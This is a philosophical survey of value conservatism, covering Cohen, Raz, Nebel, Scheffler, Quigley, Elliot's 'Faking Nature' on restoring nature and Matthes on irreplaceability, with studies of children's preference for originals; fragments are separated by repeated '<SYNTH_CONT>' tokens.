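The sculptor could still say that he respects the old statue, since he is destroying it only for the sake of greater beauty. To answer him, Raz's defender needs to say what respect is for. Matthes (2013), in *Engaging with the Past*, argues that reasons to preserve things depend on reasons to engage with them, so there would be no reason to preserve even the *Mona Lisa* if nobody could ever engage with it. He thinks of engagement as a response to the specific ways in which a thing is valuable. So although people will be able to enjoy the new statue just as they could enjoy the old, looking at the new one is not a way of engaging with the old one, and melting the old one ends everyone's chance to engage with it.

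Raz accepts that one should always take the best action available, though a maximizer might say he has exempted some choices from this requirement. He denies that the best action must be the one that produces the most value. If he is choosing between a good performance of Janáček's opera *Jenůfa*, Gerry Cohen's new book and a dance party, one of these may be the best way to spend the evening, but he sees no sense in asking which would produce the most good. He does think it makes sense to maximize money or educational opportunities. When more than one person is affected, he also finds it hard to deny that numbers count, and that we should give a benefit to two people rather than the same benefit to one.

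The statue case differs from both the evening out and the benefits to several people. Raz might doubt that figures such as 100 and 101 mean much for works of art. Even if they do, he can accept that the new statue would be better than the old one but deny that this makes melting the old one the better action.

Respect differs from personal attachment. Raz discusses Saint-Exupéry's Little Prince, who cries when he finds a garden of roses that look just like the one he had thought unique. He later learns that his own rose is special because he has watered and sheltered it. Raz agrees that personal meaning comes from such shared history and work, but says that some duties rest on the impersonal value of things. The prince has no duty to water the other roses, but if they are valuable, he shouldn't trample them.

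### Use, appreciation and love

In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson argued that respect is one of several ways of valuing things, and that goods differ in how people should value them as well as in how much. People use hammers, appreciate paintings, respect fellow citizens and love their daughters. To use something, in her sense, is to subordinate it to one's own purposes without regard for any value it has for its own sake. A person can therefore estimate a thing's value correctly and still value it in the wrong way. The philosopher David Velleman similarly writes in *A Right of Self-Termination?* that to be valuable is to merit some kind of valuing, such as respect, love, admiration or desire.

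Anderson was mainly concerned with the limits of markets. People who trade goods usually treat them as things to use, and it makes sense to compare such goods by price. She thought it was a mistake to treat goods this way when they call for different treatment. Suppose a consultant reports that a college's chapel is worth £4 million and that student flats built in its place would be worth £6 million. Both figures may be accurate estimates of what buyers would pay. But students would use the flats, while people appreciate the chapel, worship in it and perhaps love it. The college now knows which building would sell for more, but not which one it has more reason to want.

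The college still has to decide, and a housing shortage may be a good reason to give up the chapel. Anderson would have its members ask which choice adequately expresses the attitudes they ought to have towards the people and things involved. This is much less definite than a calculation, and members who agree about all the attitudes could still disagree about the chapel. In practice, her view is most useful as a way to check, before comparing two totals, whether the same kind of valuing is appropriate to both things.

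Both statues are things to appreciate, and someone who appreciates bronzes may well judge one to be finer than the other. Anderson's view counts against melting the old statue only if appreciating a statue properly includes seeing a reason not to destroy it. That is plausible, but it does not follow from the fact that there are different ways of valuing things.

### Human lives

The case for respect is strongest for human lives. Scanlon held that to appreciate the value of human life is primarily to see reasons not to destroy lives, to protect them and to want them to go well, rather than reasons to create more of them. A couple can value human life and still decide against having a third child who would have been happy, but a landlord who kills a tenant to make room for a happier one has completely failed to value it.

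Whether we owe more respect to more valuable things matters a great deal for replacement. On the alternative Hurka describes, constraints are stronger when they concern greater values, just as it is worse to cause intense pain than mild pain. That seems right for works of art, since it is worse to burn a masterpiece than a competent sketch. But Raz (2001), in *Respecting people*, says that our duty to respect people's lives does not vary with how good the contents of those lives are. He allows that we may owe less respect to the life of a murderer, but someone having a dull decade has as strong a claim not to be killed as someone having a splendid one. So even if a replacement would have a better life, our duty to the existing person is no weaker.

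Respect can also require people to create new things. Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is that we should maximize the number of happy lives, other things being equal. The other is that humanity has final value, and sustaining it is the appropriate response to that value. Humanity lasts only if new people are born, just as a college lasts only if it elects new fellows, so sustaining either requires new members. It requires only enough of them to keep the group going, whereas someone who is maximizing happy lives has a reason to add another whenever they can.

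Scanlon's view also affects what people think is bad about extinction. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek 2020) reports that Elizabeth Finneron-Burns and Frick have joined him in denying that preventing many people from coming into existence would make extinction wrong. They argue that nobody has an interest in being brought into existence. Both still think that causing extinction would be wrong for other reasons.

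There may still be a reason to create happy people. *Against conditional beneficence*, a reply to Frick, distinguishes having a reason to bring valuable beings into existence from treating those beings as interchangeable means to a good state of the world. Someone could welcome a new child for the child's own sake and still refuse to count the child as compensation for a death. Respecting existing people is therefore compatible with promoting the existence of more, provided that nobody kills existing people to make room for new ones.

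### Manuscripts in a flood

A librarian looks after the only copy of an old poem, worth 50. A poet asks to scrape the parchment clean and write a new poem on it, which would be worth 52. No other parchment is available, and nobody is especially fond of the old poem. If the librarian's only aim is to promote value, she should let him. Suppose instead she thinks the reason not to destroy something weighs a tenth more than the thing's value. Then her reason to refuse weighs 55, which is more than the new poem's 52, so she should refuse.

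Now suppose the poet found his own parchment and finished the new poem last week. The river floods, and the librarian has time to carry out only one manuscript. The flood, not the librarian, will destroy the one she leaves behind, so her reason not to destroy things doesn't favour either. She still has a reason to protect both, and she should take the new one because it is better. It makes no difference that the old poem has been in the library longer, unless its history has added value that the figure of 50 left out.

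Her hardest case is having to destroy one thing to protect others. Water is pouring through a gap in the wall towards two more manuscripts, each worth 50, and she can stop it only by stuffing the old poem into the gap, which will ruin it. If she should promote value, she should do it, because she will save 100 and lose 50. She should also do it if her reason not to destroy the old poem weighs 55. She should refuse only if that reason weighs more than 100, but then she would also have had to refuse the poet even if his new poem had been worth 99. Few people would protect a manuscript that strictly, but almost nobody would force a person into the gap to save two others from drowning. This suggests that respect for people includes a much stronger constraint than respect for manuscripts does.

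All three manuscripts already exist, so a preference for existing things can't explain why the librarian hesitates at the gap. If anything, that preference favours using the old poem, because two existing manuscripts would then survive instead of one. A reason not to destroy things and a reason to keep existing things usually lead to the same choice about a statue, but here they conflict. Anyone who bases value conservatism on respect has to say which of the two reasons respect supports.

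Neglect is harder to classify. Suppose the librarian spends the repair budget on new poems and lets damp ruin the old one over thirty years. She didn't scrape the parchment, but she was responsible for the library and knew what would happen. Respect includes protecting things, so she had some reason to pay for repairs. If that reason is weaker than her reason not to scrape the parchment, a slightly better new poem might justify letting the old one rot even if it wouldn't justify destroying it. A college that wants to replace its chapel could exploit this difference by leaving the roof unrepaired, so anyone judging such a proposal should ask who was responsible for the repairs.

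## What the reason to keep depends on

A librarian might refuse to let a poet scrape an old poem off its parchment simply because the poem exists and is valuable, because she loves it, or because scraping the parchment would be bad for the poem. If her love for the poem is the only reason to keep it, a successor who can't stand it doesn't have that reason.

The *ground* of a reason is the fact that explains why we have it. The ground determines which things people have a reason to keep, and which people have that reason. *Cohen-Conservatism revisited* reports that someone at the 2008 workshop raised this issue with Cohen. If it is reasonable to prefer the old thing to a better replacement, something about the old thing must make it so, perhaps its existence or its historical connection to us.

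### Three principles

Nebel distinguishes three principles that philosophers had seldom separated.

1. *Existential conservatism* is Cohen's principle. If an existing thing has final value, we have reason to preserve it, even when something of equal or greater value could replace it.
2. *Attitudinal conservatism* comes from Samuel Scheffler. If we value something that is worth valuing, we have reason to preserve it, even when something of equal or greater value could replace it.
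3. *Object-affecting conservatism* is Nebel's own proposal. If a thing has status-value, we have reason to preserve it when, and because, its preservation is good for it. This holds even when something no less worth caring about for its own sake could replace it.

A thing has *status-value* if it is worth caring about for its own sake. People are the clearest example. The name "existential conservatism" can mislead, because McPherson also uses it for his own view, which is a general appreciation of the given world.

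An existential conservative thinks everyone has a reason to keep the old poem. An attitudinal conservative thinks only people who value it have a reason. An object-affecting conservative thinks everyone has a reason, but only if events can be good or bad for a poem. All three principles concern preservation, so anyone with a reason not to scrape the parchment also has a reason to protect it by mending the library roof.

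### Two dresses that belonged to Diana

Nebel agrees with Cohen that we shouldn't treat a fine statue as a mere vessel of value, but he denies that this gives us a reason to keep it. He compares two swaps to show why.

In the first case, two strangers end up with each other's ten-dollar bills and have nothing to regret. In the second, you own one of Princess Diana's dresses and value it because it was hers. You lose it in acquiring another of her dresses, which is equally valuable and in the same way. If final value were enough reason to preserve something, you would have a reason for regret that the strangers don't have. Nebel finds it far from obvious that you have one.

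A person can accept a replacement without making the mistake Cohen describes, which is to treat things as containers for a quantity of value. For example, you could welcome the second dress because it was Diana's. The example of Jill, who destroys her own paintings to make new ones, showed the same gap in his argument.

The example of the dresses is not decisive, because an owner who missed the first dress might be thinking of a particular evening when Diana wore it, and then the two dresses would not be valuable in quite the same way. Cohen could also say that nothing deeper explains his principle. But then it should hold for every existing thing with final value, and Nebel thinks it doesn't.

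### Sandcastles and pleasant sensations

We may be sorry when the tide takes a sandcastle or rain washes away a chalk drawing on the pavement, but we have no reason to make them last as long as possible. Cohen had made a similar point about bonfires and shooting stars, and thought it was in their nature to disappear. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin suggested that prolonging a conversation or a musical performance for ever would ruin it or make it less valuable.

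Nebel replies that this is the wrong explanation for Cohen to give. If we let the sandcastle go because preserving it would lower its value, we seem to care mainly about its value, which is what Cohen accused the maximizer of doing. Nebel also thinks that even if a spray could preserve the chalk drawing for centuries without changing its value, we would have no conservative reason to use it.

Bodily pleasure is a harder case for Cohen. Someone having her back rubbed enjoys a sensation that is good for its own sake, but she has no reason to keep it if a slightly different movement would feel slightly better. Nebel sets aside pleasures that respond to something else of value, such as a father's delight in his daughter's success. The father wouldn't want that delight to end abruptly so that he could take greater delight in his dinner, but that is because his daughter and her success matter.

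Cohen's defenders could restrict his principle to objects. That would give the right answer about the back rub, but they would have to explain why a valuable object deserves loyalty and a valuable experience doesn't. The reason to keep an object would then depend on whatever explains that difference, and the object's existence and final value would be only part of the basis for it.

### A lost book and a ruined college

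Aristotle is thought to have written a second book of the *Poetics*, which has not survived. We would have reason to recover it if we could, but existential conservatism can't explain why, because the book no longer exists. This might not be a flaw in the view, since some other principle could explain why we should look for lost books.

Existential conservatism has a problem when something valuable has taken the lost thing's place. Nebel imagines that we discover a fake of Aristotle's second book, written by the medieval philosopher Averroes, and can get the original back only by destroying the fake. The fake exists and may well have final value, so an existential conservative has a reason to keep it and no conservative reason to restore the original. Nebel thinks our loyalty should lie with Aristotle's book.

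He applies the same test to the example in which All Souls College turns itself into a Christian rock label. If the fellows regretted this the next morning and could reverse everything, Cohen would surely want them to. But if the rock label has any final value, Cohen's principle gives them some reason to keep it and no reason to bring back the college. According to Quigley, Cohen accepted that his principle favours a newly created thing over a lost one, but regarded this as a shortcoming.

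### Valuing as the ground

Scheffler distinguishes valuing something from recognizing that it is valuable. A person who values an old theatre sees herself as having reasons to look after it, and would be upset if it closed. She can recognize that the opera house across town is just as valuable without having these attitudes towards it. So valuing a thing involves being attached to it, and Scheffler holds that we can be attached only to things we are acquainted with. This explains why the reason favours existing things. Nobody is acquainted with a theatre that doesn't exist yet, so we can't love the replacement now, even if we would come to love it just as much.

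The attitudinal view also gives better answers to Nebel's tests. We regret losing a thing, and not only its value, because we were attached to the thing. We value a pavement drawing partly because it will fade, so valuing it doesn't involve wanting to keep it for ever. We don't become attached to single sensations, although we may be attached to a kind of sensation. Nebel suggests that if people lost the capacity for sexual pleasure but gained more intellectual pleasure, we would have reason to regret the loss even if they felt better overall. The fellows of All Souls would still be attached to the old college the next morning, and they would have had little time to become attached to the record label.

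Scheffler may have only described people who think they have this reason, without justifying it. The philosopher Hilary Greaves raises this doubt in a review of his book *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, where he explains our concern for our successors partly by our love of humanity. She observes that this may only replace the question "why worry about future generations?" with "why love humanity?". Similarly, somebody who asks why he should keep a statue learns little from being told that people who value statues want to keep them. Scheffler requires that the thing be worth valuing, which rules out a reason to keep worthless things. But the maximizing sculptor agrees that the old statue is worth valuing, and asks why anyone's attachment to it should count for more than its value does.

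### Things that other people value, or nobody does

Nebel's own objection is that attitudinal conservatism covers too little. He doesn't value opera, Christianity, Slavic literature or other people's children, but he has some reason to preserve all of them. If he could easily save them, it would be wrong to let them perish just to make way for things he likes better.

Everyone has a reason not to let others be harmed, but Nebel argues that this doesn't fully explain why we should save things that other people value and we don't. Suppose a neighbour loves his old piano, and losing it would make his life worse by 10 units. The loss would make way for another piano, which he would come to love enough to improve his life by 11. Concern for his welfare favours letting the old piano go, since he would be slightly better off overall. Nebel thinks that we should still save it if we easily can.

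We have reason to prevent the destruction of valuable things even when nobody admires them, such as a great painting lying unrecognized in an attic or a marsh that nobody appreciates. Perhaps people ought to value such things, but the attitudinal reason depends on whether anybody does. Nobody is fond of the statue in the sculptor's workshop either, so an attitudinal conservative has no objection to melting it.

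Nebel also mentions planets and stretches of wilderness that humans have never visited. He thinks we have reason to preserve them if we can, even if more beautiful planets would replace them, but we can't value them if valuing something requires being acquainted with it. People's intuitions about these cases are less reliable. When Chappell considered the frozen Antarctic lake, he thought it would be less bad for God to alter its organisms before anyone had discovered them than afterwards. Scheffler can explain that difference, whereas on Cohen's view the discovery should be irrelevant. The attic painting and the neighbour's piano are better evidence against Scheffler than the planets are.

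### What is good for the thing itself

Nebel thinks Cohen was right to criticize people who care only about value, but that their real mistake is about what value is. On Moore's view, goodness is a single property that many different things share. Replacing one good thing with an equally good one loses no goodness, just as replacing one three-gram weight with another loses no mass. This view makes it hard to object to replacing a person with someone slightly happier.

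Nebel replaces Moore's single property with several kinds of value, two of which matter here. Status-value is a standing rather than an amount, and he compares it to the Kantian idea that people have dignity instead of a price. A thing's *good* is how well or badly things go for it. This can increase or decrease, but each individual has its own good, and yours and mine don't add up to a larger good that belongs to someone. If something has status-value, we have reason to want things to go well for it.

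Both conditions matter. Things can go well or badly for the Nazi Party, but it isn't worth caring about for its own sake, so we have no reason to want it to survive. Pleasure is worth having as an end, but we care about it only for the sake of the person who feels it, so the woman having the back rub can trade one sensation for another.

With these two ideas, Nebel can explain why an existing statue has an advantage over a merely possible one:

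1. The old statue has status-value, so we have reason to want things to go well for it.
2. Chipping a sculpture is bad for it, and grinding it up to reuse the material is even worse.
3. If the sculptor never makes the new statue, this isn't worse for the new statue, because there is no such statue for it to be worse for.
4. So we have a reason to keep the old statue for its own sake, and no matching reason to make the new one for *its* sake.

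Many philosophers accept that existing can't be better for someone than never existing at all, and the third step applies this principle to statues. On this view, a couple who decide against having a child have not made that child worse off. Death can still be bad for someone, even though the dead don't exist, because a person who dies at thirty did exist, and we can compare the life she had with the longer and better one she would have had. Likewise, a friendship that lasts fifty years can go better than the same friendship cut off after ten.

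An opponent can accept the principle without accepting the conclusion. Being created may be good for someone without being *better* for them than never existing, and that may be enough to give us a reason to create them. Nebel's argument therefore also depends on the claim that we have reason to promote a thing's good only when it could be better or worse off.

His explanation also gives no reason to prefer a vastly better replacement. Even if the new statue would be worth 1,000, the sculptor would have no reason to make it for its own sake. Cohen thought a large enough improvement could justify the loss. A defender of Nebel's principle can agree, but has to find the reason elsewhere, perhaps in how the new statue would benefit the people who saw it.

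### Whether a statue has a good of its own

Nebel's argument works well for people. For the bronze, it depends on the claim that melting a statue is bad for the statue. Many people will find that claim odd, because a statue has no point of view and feels nothing when it is melted.

On the narrowest account, things can be good only for beings that can feel. Nebel finds this too restrictive, since water and sunlight are good for a plant. The philosopher Richard Kraut includes artifacts, since something can be good for an artifact by helping it serve its purpose. Judith Jarvis Thomson went further and held that things can be good for any inanimate object, but that what is good for an object other than an artifact depends on what human beings want. Nebel prefers the broader accounts but does not insist on them.

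Even a broad account may not protect every artwork. Nebel suggests that what is good for a work may depend on what the artist intended, which explains why it can be bad for a chalk drawing if someone hoses it off, but not if it fades over the following weeks. If so, a sculptor who always intended to recast his bronze after ten years might not harm it by melting it then. And if what is good for a thing depended entirely on what people want, it would be hard to see what could be bad for a statue that nobody wanted.

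Philosophers also disagree about whether artworks meet the other condition, having final value. Nicholas Stang argues in *Artworks are Not Valuable for Their Own Sake* that they don't, and accuses his opponents of using a double standard. In reply, *Artworks are valuable for their own sake* rejects his charges and holds that an artwork's worth doesn't derive from the pleasure or education it provides. If Stang is right, neither existential conservatism nor Nebel's view protects paintings.

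Ecosystems are an intermediate case. It sounds natural to say that dumping radioactive waste is bad for a marsh and that bulldozing it is worse. L. W. Sumner was prepared to think that mountains and stars can fare better or worse, but he doubted that this gives us any reason to want them to fare better. Someone who takes the same view of marshes can still want to protect the frogs. A similar doubt arises about humanity as a whole, because a species isn't a person.

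According to Nebel, readers who accept only the narrow account can add another principle, such as Scheffler's, to cover artworks and places, conclude that the wish to keep such things has no justification, or reject his principle, which he does not insist is true. His principle is most convincing when applied to people and animals. Most people already accept that it is wrong to kill a person to make room for a better one, and his principle adds an explanation of why the better person's prospects don't make up for the death.

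### Quigley's attachments

Quigley doubts that Nebel's principle passes the restoration test any better than Cohen's. Nebel's examples don't settle the matter because the replacements, a fake Aristotle and a Christian rock label, are plausibly worth less than the originals, and anyone would want the better thing back. A proper test needs a replacement that is at least as good, such as a reformed All Souls worth 101 when the old one was worth 100.

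On Nebel's principle, the reformed college has status-value too, and undoing the reforms would be bad for it. Quigley asks why the old college should still have status-value once it has gone. Even if we owe it something, as we may owe respect to the dead, he thinks any bias should favour the college that now exists, since the old one has already been harmed. Nebel could reply that, unlike a college that never existed, the old college has a history that its return might improve. But then both colleges have a claim, and Nebel allows that the successor's may sometimes be better, so the reply does not support a general preference for the original.

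Quigley's own account keeps Scheffler's idea of attachment but bases it on familiarity instead of acquaintance. Familiarity comes in degrees, and someone can gain it quickly by spending a month rebuilding a car's engine or slowly by living in a house for years. But a person too absorbed in work to notice the house may never become attached to it. Familiarity also outlasts its object, as when a woman still remembers which stair creaked in a childhood home that has been torn down. Breaking an attachment is painful, and that harm is a reason to keep or restore its object.

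This avoids a difficulty that Nebel found in Scheffler's view. If we can't be acquainted with the old college once it is gone, we must be attached to our memories of it, and it is unclear why that gives us a reason to restore the college itself. If thinking about a lost thing is enough, thinking about a future thing might be enough too, in which case the preference for what has existed disappears.

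Quigley accepts that result. He describes someone who has spent many years designing her dream home, down to the decor. A benefactor could build it for her, or build a very different house that is slightly more valuable. Quigley thinks the dream home is clearly the better gift, even if she would eventually value the other house slightly more. People are usually attached to things that already exist because those are easier to become familiar with, but the reason can also support creating something that has never existed.

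The dream home example also helps explain the case of the neighbour's piano, because giving someone a thing he will eventually prefer can still show disregard for what he cares about now. But Quigley calls it disrespectful to ignore the dream home, and disrespect differs from the pain of a broken attachment. If respect for people's attachments is part of the reason to keep things, his account has to appeal to more than the harm of losing them.

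Quigley doubts that wanting to preserve the remote planets has much to do with the conservatism almost everyone shares. Most people happily eat factory-farmed pigs and cows, which have a far stronger claim to status-value than a planet does. If a distant ecosystem does matter for its own sake, he would rather attribute this to something like moral rights than to conservatism.

The drawback of Quigley's account is that the reason to keep something fades as people's attachments to it fade. Just after the reforms, the fellows of All Souls have a strong reason to undo them. Forty years later, when almost nobody remembers the old college and the new one has devoted members of its own, that reason has weakened or now favours keeping the new college. That seems right about colleges. It is more worrying when somebody can make the attachments fade on purpose. A town council that wanted to demolish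 a theatre could close it for a generation, after which no one would miss it and this reason to keep it would be gone.

Quigley also has to count attachments to bad things. He accepts that people suffer a real harm when they lose a way of life, even if justice requires them to give it up. Because he counts broken attachments among the bad results of replacing a thing, he sees no conflict in the end between conservatism and maximizing value.

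His answer to Greaves's kind of doubt is that people who are always ready to trade up are less contented. But this works only for people who don't think about it much. A husband who stays with his wife because constantly comparing her with the alternatives would make him unhappy has already compared her with them.

### Five cases

For each of five cases, the table shows whether each ground gives us a reason to keep or restore the old thing when something equally good or slightly better could exist instead.

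| Case | Existential | Attitudinal | Object-affecting | Attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a chalk drawing after the artist meant it to fade | Yes | No, if we value it as a passing thing | No, because lasting longer isn't good for it | Only if someone is attached to it and would be hurt by its loss |
| Keeping a pleasant sensation | Yes | No | No, because pleasure lacks status-value | No, because people rarely become attached to a single sensation |
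| Restoring the old All Souls when the reformed college is as good | No; the reason favours the reformed college | Yes, if we can still value a thing that has gone | Unclear, because both colleges may have a claim | Yes, but less as attachments fade |
| Keeping an opera house that only other people value | Yes | No, though we have a separate reason not to harm them | Yes, if it has status-value and a good of its own | Yes, for the sake of the people attached to it |
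| Keeping a fine statue that nobody is fond of | Yes | No | Yes, if it has status-value and a good of its own | No |

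## What a thing's origin and history add to its value

Two bronzes from the same mould may look identical even if one stood in a town square through a siege and the other left the foundry last week. Anyone comparing an old thing with its replacement has to decide whether such a difference in history affects their value. The best-known argument that it does uses the example of a mining company and some sand dunes.

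### A promise to put the dunes back

In *Faking Nature* (1982), Robert Elliot imagines a company that wants to mine coastal dunes for rutile, a titanium ore. Everyone, including the company, agrees that the dunes have value apart from their usefulness. The company promises to restore them exactly after mining. Elliot calls the reasoning behind this promise the *restoration thesis*, which holds that creating something of equal value later makes up for destroying what was there.

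Such promises were taken seriously in Australia at the time. Doug Anthony, the deputy prime minister, suggested that sand mining could resume on Fraser Island once the public knew more about the mining companies' reclamation work. An official inquiry disagreed, arguing that even if all the plants grew back, the island would never again seem a wild refuge.

Elliot thought that actual restorations mostly failed, and that pointing this out was the best way to oppose them. But he also wanted to know whether anyone could reasonably object to a perfect one.

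1. Some of what makes the dunes valuable, such as their variety of plants and animals, would be just as good whatever had produced it. The company could in principle bring all of this back.
2. People also value some things for their origin. If the council had to destroy a sculpture in your garden to lay a sewer, you wouldn't accept a replica as full compensation, even if no expert could tell the two apart.
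3. People value wild places partly for their origin, because natural processes formed them without human help and connect them with a distant past.
4. The company can't reproduce this origin. However closely the new dunes resemble the old ones, they will be the company's work.
5. So even a perfect restoration would not bring back the full value of the dunes.

By "natural" Elliot means something like "unmodified by human activity", which is a matter of degree. He doesn't think everything natural is good, since diseases are natural too. He also doesn't think fencing off a national park turns it into an artifact, because preventing damage is different from repairing it.

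An engineer might object that two places exactly alike must be equally valuable. Elliot replies that this assumes past events can't affect a place's value, which is the point in dispute. The reply is fair, but the argument then depends on the second step, and the sculpture is a poor example because you may just be attached to it. In a better example of his, someone promises you a Vermeer for your birthday and gives you an exact replica of one that no longer exists. You never owned the lost painting, so attachment to it can't explain your disappointment.

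Suppose the dunes are worth 100, and 15 of that comes from their origin. The restored dunes would be worth 85. A maximizing consequentialist can accept both figures, and will turn the company down unless the minerals are worth more than 15. So Elliot gives a reason to think the replacement is worse than it looks, whereas Cohen claimed we have a reason to refuse even a better one. Elliot also grants that other considerations may outweigh his reason.

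### What knowing the origin changes

Elliot had long admired a stand of mountain ash, a tall Australian eucalypt, for its straight trees and even spacing. Then he learned that people had planted it to replace a forest that had burnt down. This explained the trees' uniformity, and he began to see the stand differently and value it less. He thinks someone who understands forests responds to what they are and how they came about, much as someone who knows art history sees more in a painting.

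Elliot gives the same answer to critics who say the comparison with forgery fails because a forest has no artist. They argue that we judge a painting partly by what the painter meant to do, and nobody meant anything by a wild forest. Elliot agrees that nature isn't art, but replies that an informed judgment about a forest still depends on what kind of forest it is, which includes how it came to exist.

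But the planted trees did look different to a trained eye. After a perfect restoration nobody could see a difference, so the origin would have to matter by itself. Elliot thinks it does, and describes John, who loves wilderness, in three situations. In the first, a machine gives John the experience of hiking through wilderness. In the second, he walks through a convincing plastic forest. In the third, he walks through a real forest that people restored after strip-mining, but he believes nobody has ever touched it. Elliot thinks John gets less than he wants each time, although the restored forest is worth far more than the plastic one.

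John has a false belief in all three cases, which makes it hard to tell whether the restored forest is worth less or John has just been deceived. A sign at the entrance explaining the forest's history would end the deception. John might still wish he were in an older forest, and that would support Elliot's view. Calling the restored forest a fake doesn't support it, because a copy that nobody passes off as the original isn't a forgery.

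### How much a restoration can recover

Elliot returned to the subject in a 1997 book with the same title. According to Andrew Light's *Contrefaire l'art ou contrefaire la nature* (2009), he renamed his target the "replacement thesis" and said more about the good that restoration can do. He also argued that a natural origin intensifies a place's other value, rather than being a value in itself. For example, if a natural origin adds a fifth, a forest otherwise worth 80 gains 16, while a bare patch of gravel worth 5 gains only 1. A disease gains nothing, since it has no other value to intensify. Elliot still held that human intervention reduces natural value. He thought natural regrowth could bring some value back over time, but could not replace what had been lost.

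Eric Katz took a harder line in his 1992 paper "The Big Lie". He argued that a restored landscape is an artifact, not nature, because people design it for their own purposes, and that making one is another way of dominating nature. The lie in the title is the claim that restorers make nature whole again. Ned Hettinger's course notes on the paper quote Katz's comparison of restoration to "putting a piece of furniture over a stain in the carpet". Katz still thought Exxon should clean up the Alaskan waters and land it had harmed, provided that nobody misunderstood what the company was doing.

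Katz's claim is harder to defend than Elliot's because it needs a fairly sharp line between nature and artifacts. He defended it again in *Further adventures in the case against restoration* (2012), but according to Hettinger's notes he allowed that artificiality comes in degrees. Building up a dune with a fence that catches windblown sand, for example, is more natural than building it with a bulldozer. Some critics compare restored places to children, who are created on purpose but then go their own way. Katz answers that restorers are more like parents who mould a child into a pianist or a tennis player. Hettinger suggests that which comparison fits may depend on whether the restorers keep managing the place or leave it alone, which seems right. Roger King, in *On the Ethical Significance of Ecological Restoration* (2019), also rejects the charge of domination and thinks restoration can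 be a collaboration with the rest of the living world.

Light (1998), in *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, distinguishes two kinds of restoration. *Malicious restoration* serves to justify damage, as the mining company's promise does. *Benevolent restoration* repairs past damage without excusing it. Light thinks only malicious restoration resembles forgery, and compares benevolent restoration to repairing a painting. Suppose movers damage the middle panel of a three-panel painting, and a skilled restorer repairs it. Nobody would call the result a fake, and the repair preserves the value of the whole.

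How much a repair preserves depends on how the restorer does it. After a man attacked Michelangelo's *Pietà* with a hammer in 1972, the Vatican reattached the pieces it could and made the rest from a plaster cast. Light accepts the philosopher Mark Sagoff's view that adding new material makes the statue partly the restorers' work, while cleaning it or reattaching its own fragments does not. Most ecological restoration adds new material, so Light concedes that it doesn't recover all the original value. But pulling out foreign plants so native ones can grow back is more like cleaning.

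Light also imagines a curator who takes a cast of the *Pietà*, knocks off the Madonna's nose to get the statue through a doorway, and then gives her a new one. The new nose might be as good as the Vatican's actual replacement, but Light thinks we should judge the two restorations differently. He argues that if a thing's origin affects its value, the restorers' reasons should count too, because they are part of that origin. Those reasons matter most to someone deciding whether to permit damage to a place. An offer to restore the place afterwards is of the malicious kind if it is meant to make the damage acceptable.

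### When history makes a thing irreplaceable

No two things have exactly the same history. Your umbrella's history is unique, but if somebody stole it you would be content with a new one. Matthes concludes that a unique history does not by itself make a thing irreplaceable.

He calls a thing irreplaceable, in the sense that matters, only if every plausible substitute would fail to be valuable *in the same way*. This differs from how much the thing is worth. The owner of an irreplaceable painting might reasonably sell it, and two prints from the same Warhol series might be perfect substitutes for each other even though burning either would be very bad.

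Matthes thinks Cohen made too many things irreplaceable. Cohen held that a bearer of value matters in addition to the value it bears, and no bearer is identical with any other, so none could ever fully replace another. Matthes imagines that you pick beautiful flowers from a field for someone you love, and a child steals them. You pick another handful and have nothing to regret. Cohen could insist that you have a very slight reason for regret, but he doesn't think you have any such reason when you replace an umbrella, which is also a particular thing. He can exclude the umbrella because his principle covers only things with final value. Matthes objects that this restriction just picks out things that already seemed irreplaceable, without explaining why they are.

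To show that a thing's history adds to its value, we need a reason why some part of that history matters. Han van Meegeren's forged Vermeers have the wrong history for someone who wants a work by Vermeer, but they are authentic Van Meegerens. So we need to know what kind of value we are looking for before we can tell which past events give a thing that value. Then we can ask whether anything else shares that past.

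If you own a teacup and a thimble that belonged to your great-grandmother, and you value them only because they were hers, they are valuable in the same way, like Diana's two dresses, and neither is irreplaceable. If she drank from the cup on her wedding day, that gives the cup a different value only if the day matters for some reason besides setting the cup apart from the thimble. There is always some further detail that distinguishes two objects. A person who let every such detail count would resemble a man Matthes describes, who cherishes every object he has ever had anything to do with and mistakes differences between objects for differences in value.

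If the dunes are valuable for being wild and ancient, the company's copy is no substitute for them, but another wild and ancient stretch of coast might be. Elliot's argument would then give us a reason to keep some wild dunes, but a reason to keep these in particular only if few others are left.

Similar reasoning can affect which species conservationists choose to save. Matthes imagines one species that has a long evolutionary branch to itself, and ten others that share a more recent ancestor. Conservationists can save either the first species or four of the ten. Counting species favours the four, but the other six have an evolutionary history similar to theirs, while nothing else has a history like that of the first.

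Matthes thinks that people who value something for its history want a connection with an important part of the past. Several things may provide the same connection, and some irreplaceable things provide none. Sass's example is *Guernica*, which connects people with Picasso, and perhaps with the Spanish Civil War, in a way that a reproduction can't.

### Children and the copying machine

Arguments about originals rely heavily on how people react to copies, and psychologists have studied these reactions in children. Hood and Bloom (2008), in *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates*, used a conjuring trick that seemed to produce exact copies of objects. In their first study, young children were less willing to accept a copy of an attachment object, such as a security blanket, than a copy of a favourite toy. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their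 security blankets*, a quarter of the children refused to let the experimenters copy their favourite object, and most of the others wanted the original back.

In the second study, the experimenters appeared to copy a metal goblet. They told six-year-olds that the goblet was special, either because it had once belonged to the Queen or because the metal was precious. The children often valued the Queen's goblet more than its copy, but showed no such preference when the goblet was special for its metal.

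The goblet is a better test of historical value than the blanket, because children are attached to their own blankets but not to a goblet they have just seen. The contrast with precious metal suggests that the children weren't simply favouring whichever object the experimenters showed them first.

It is less clear that the children thought the copies were perfect. According to the University of Bristol, they believed their objects had some further property that no machine could copy. *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind* describes a related experiment in which Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom appeared to duplicate a live hamster in front of five- and six-year-olds. The children thought the copy had more of the hamster's physical features than of its memories, and they expected it to have still fewer memories if the original had a name. If a child thinks of her blanket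 in a similar way, she may refuse the copy because she thinks something is missing from it now. Elliot's disappointed art lover, by contrast, knows the replica differs from the Vermeer only in its past.

Adults also pay far more for originals. Gelman (2019) remarks that a perfect reproduction of an O'Keeffe costs very little. But a buyer may be thinking of resale or prestige. The experiments with children help rule out those motives, because six-year-olds presumably have little interest in the art market. They show that the preference for some originals appears early, and that the preference Elliot described is not peculiar to environmentalists.

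Experiments in which children prefer originals can't show that the originals are worth more, since the children might all be making the same mistake. Such experiments could weaken the case for originals if they traced the preference to a false belief about a hidden ingredient, or to a general liking for things as they are. But someone who knew this could still prefer originals for better reasons.

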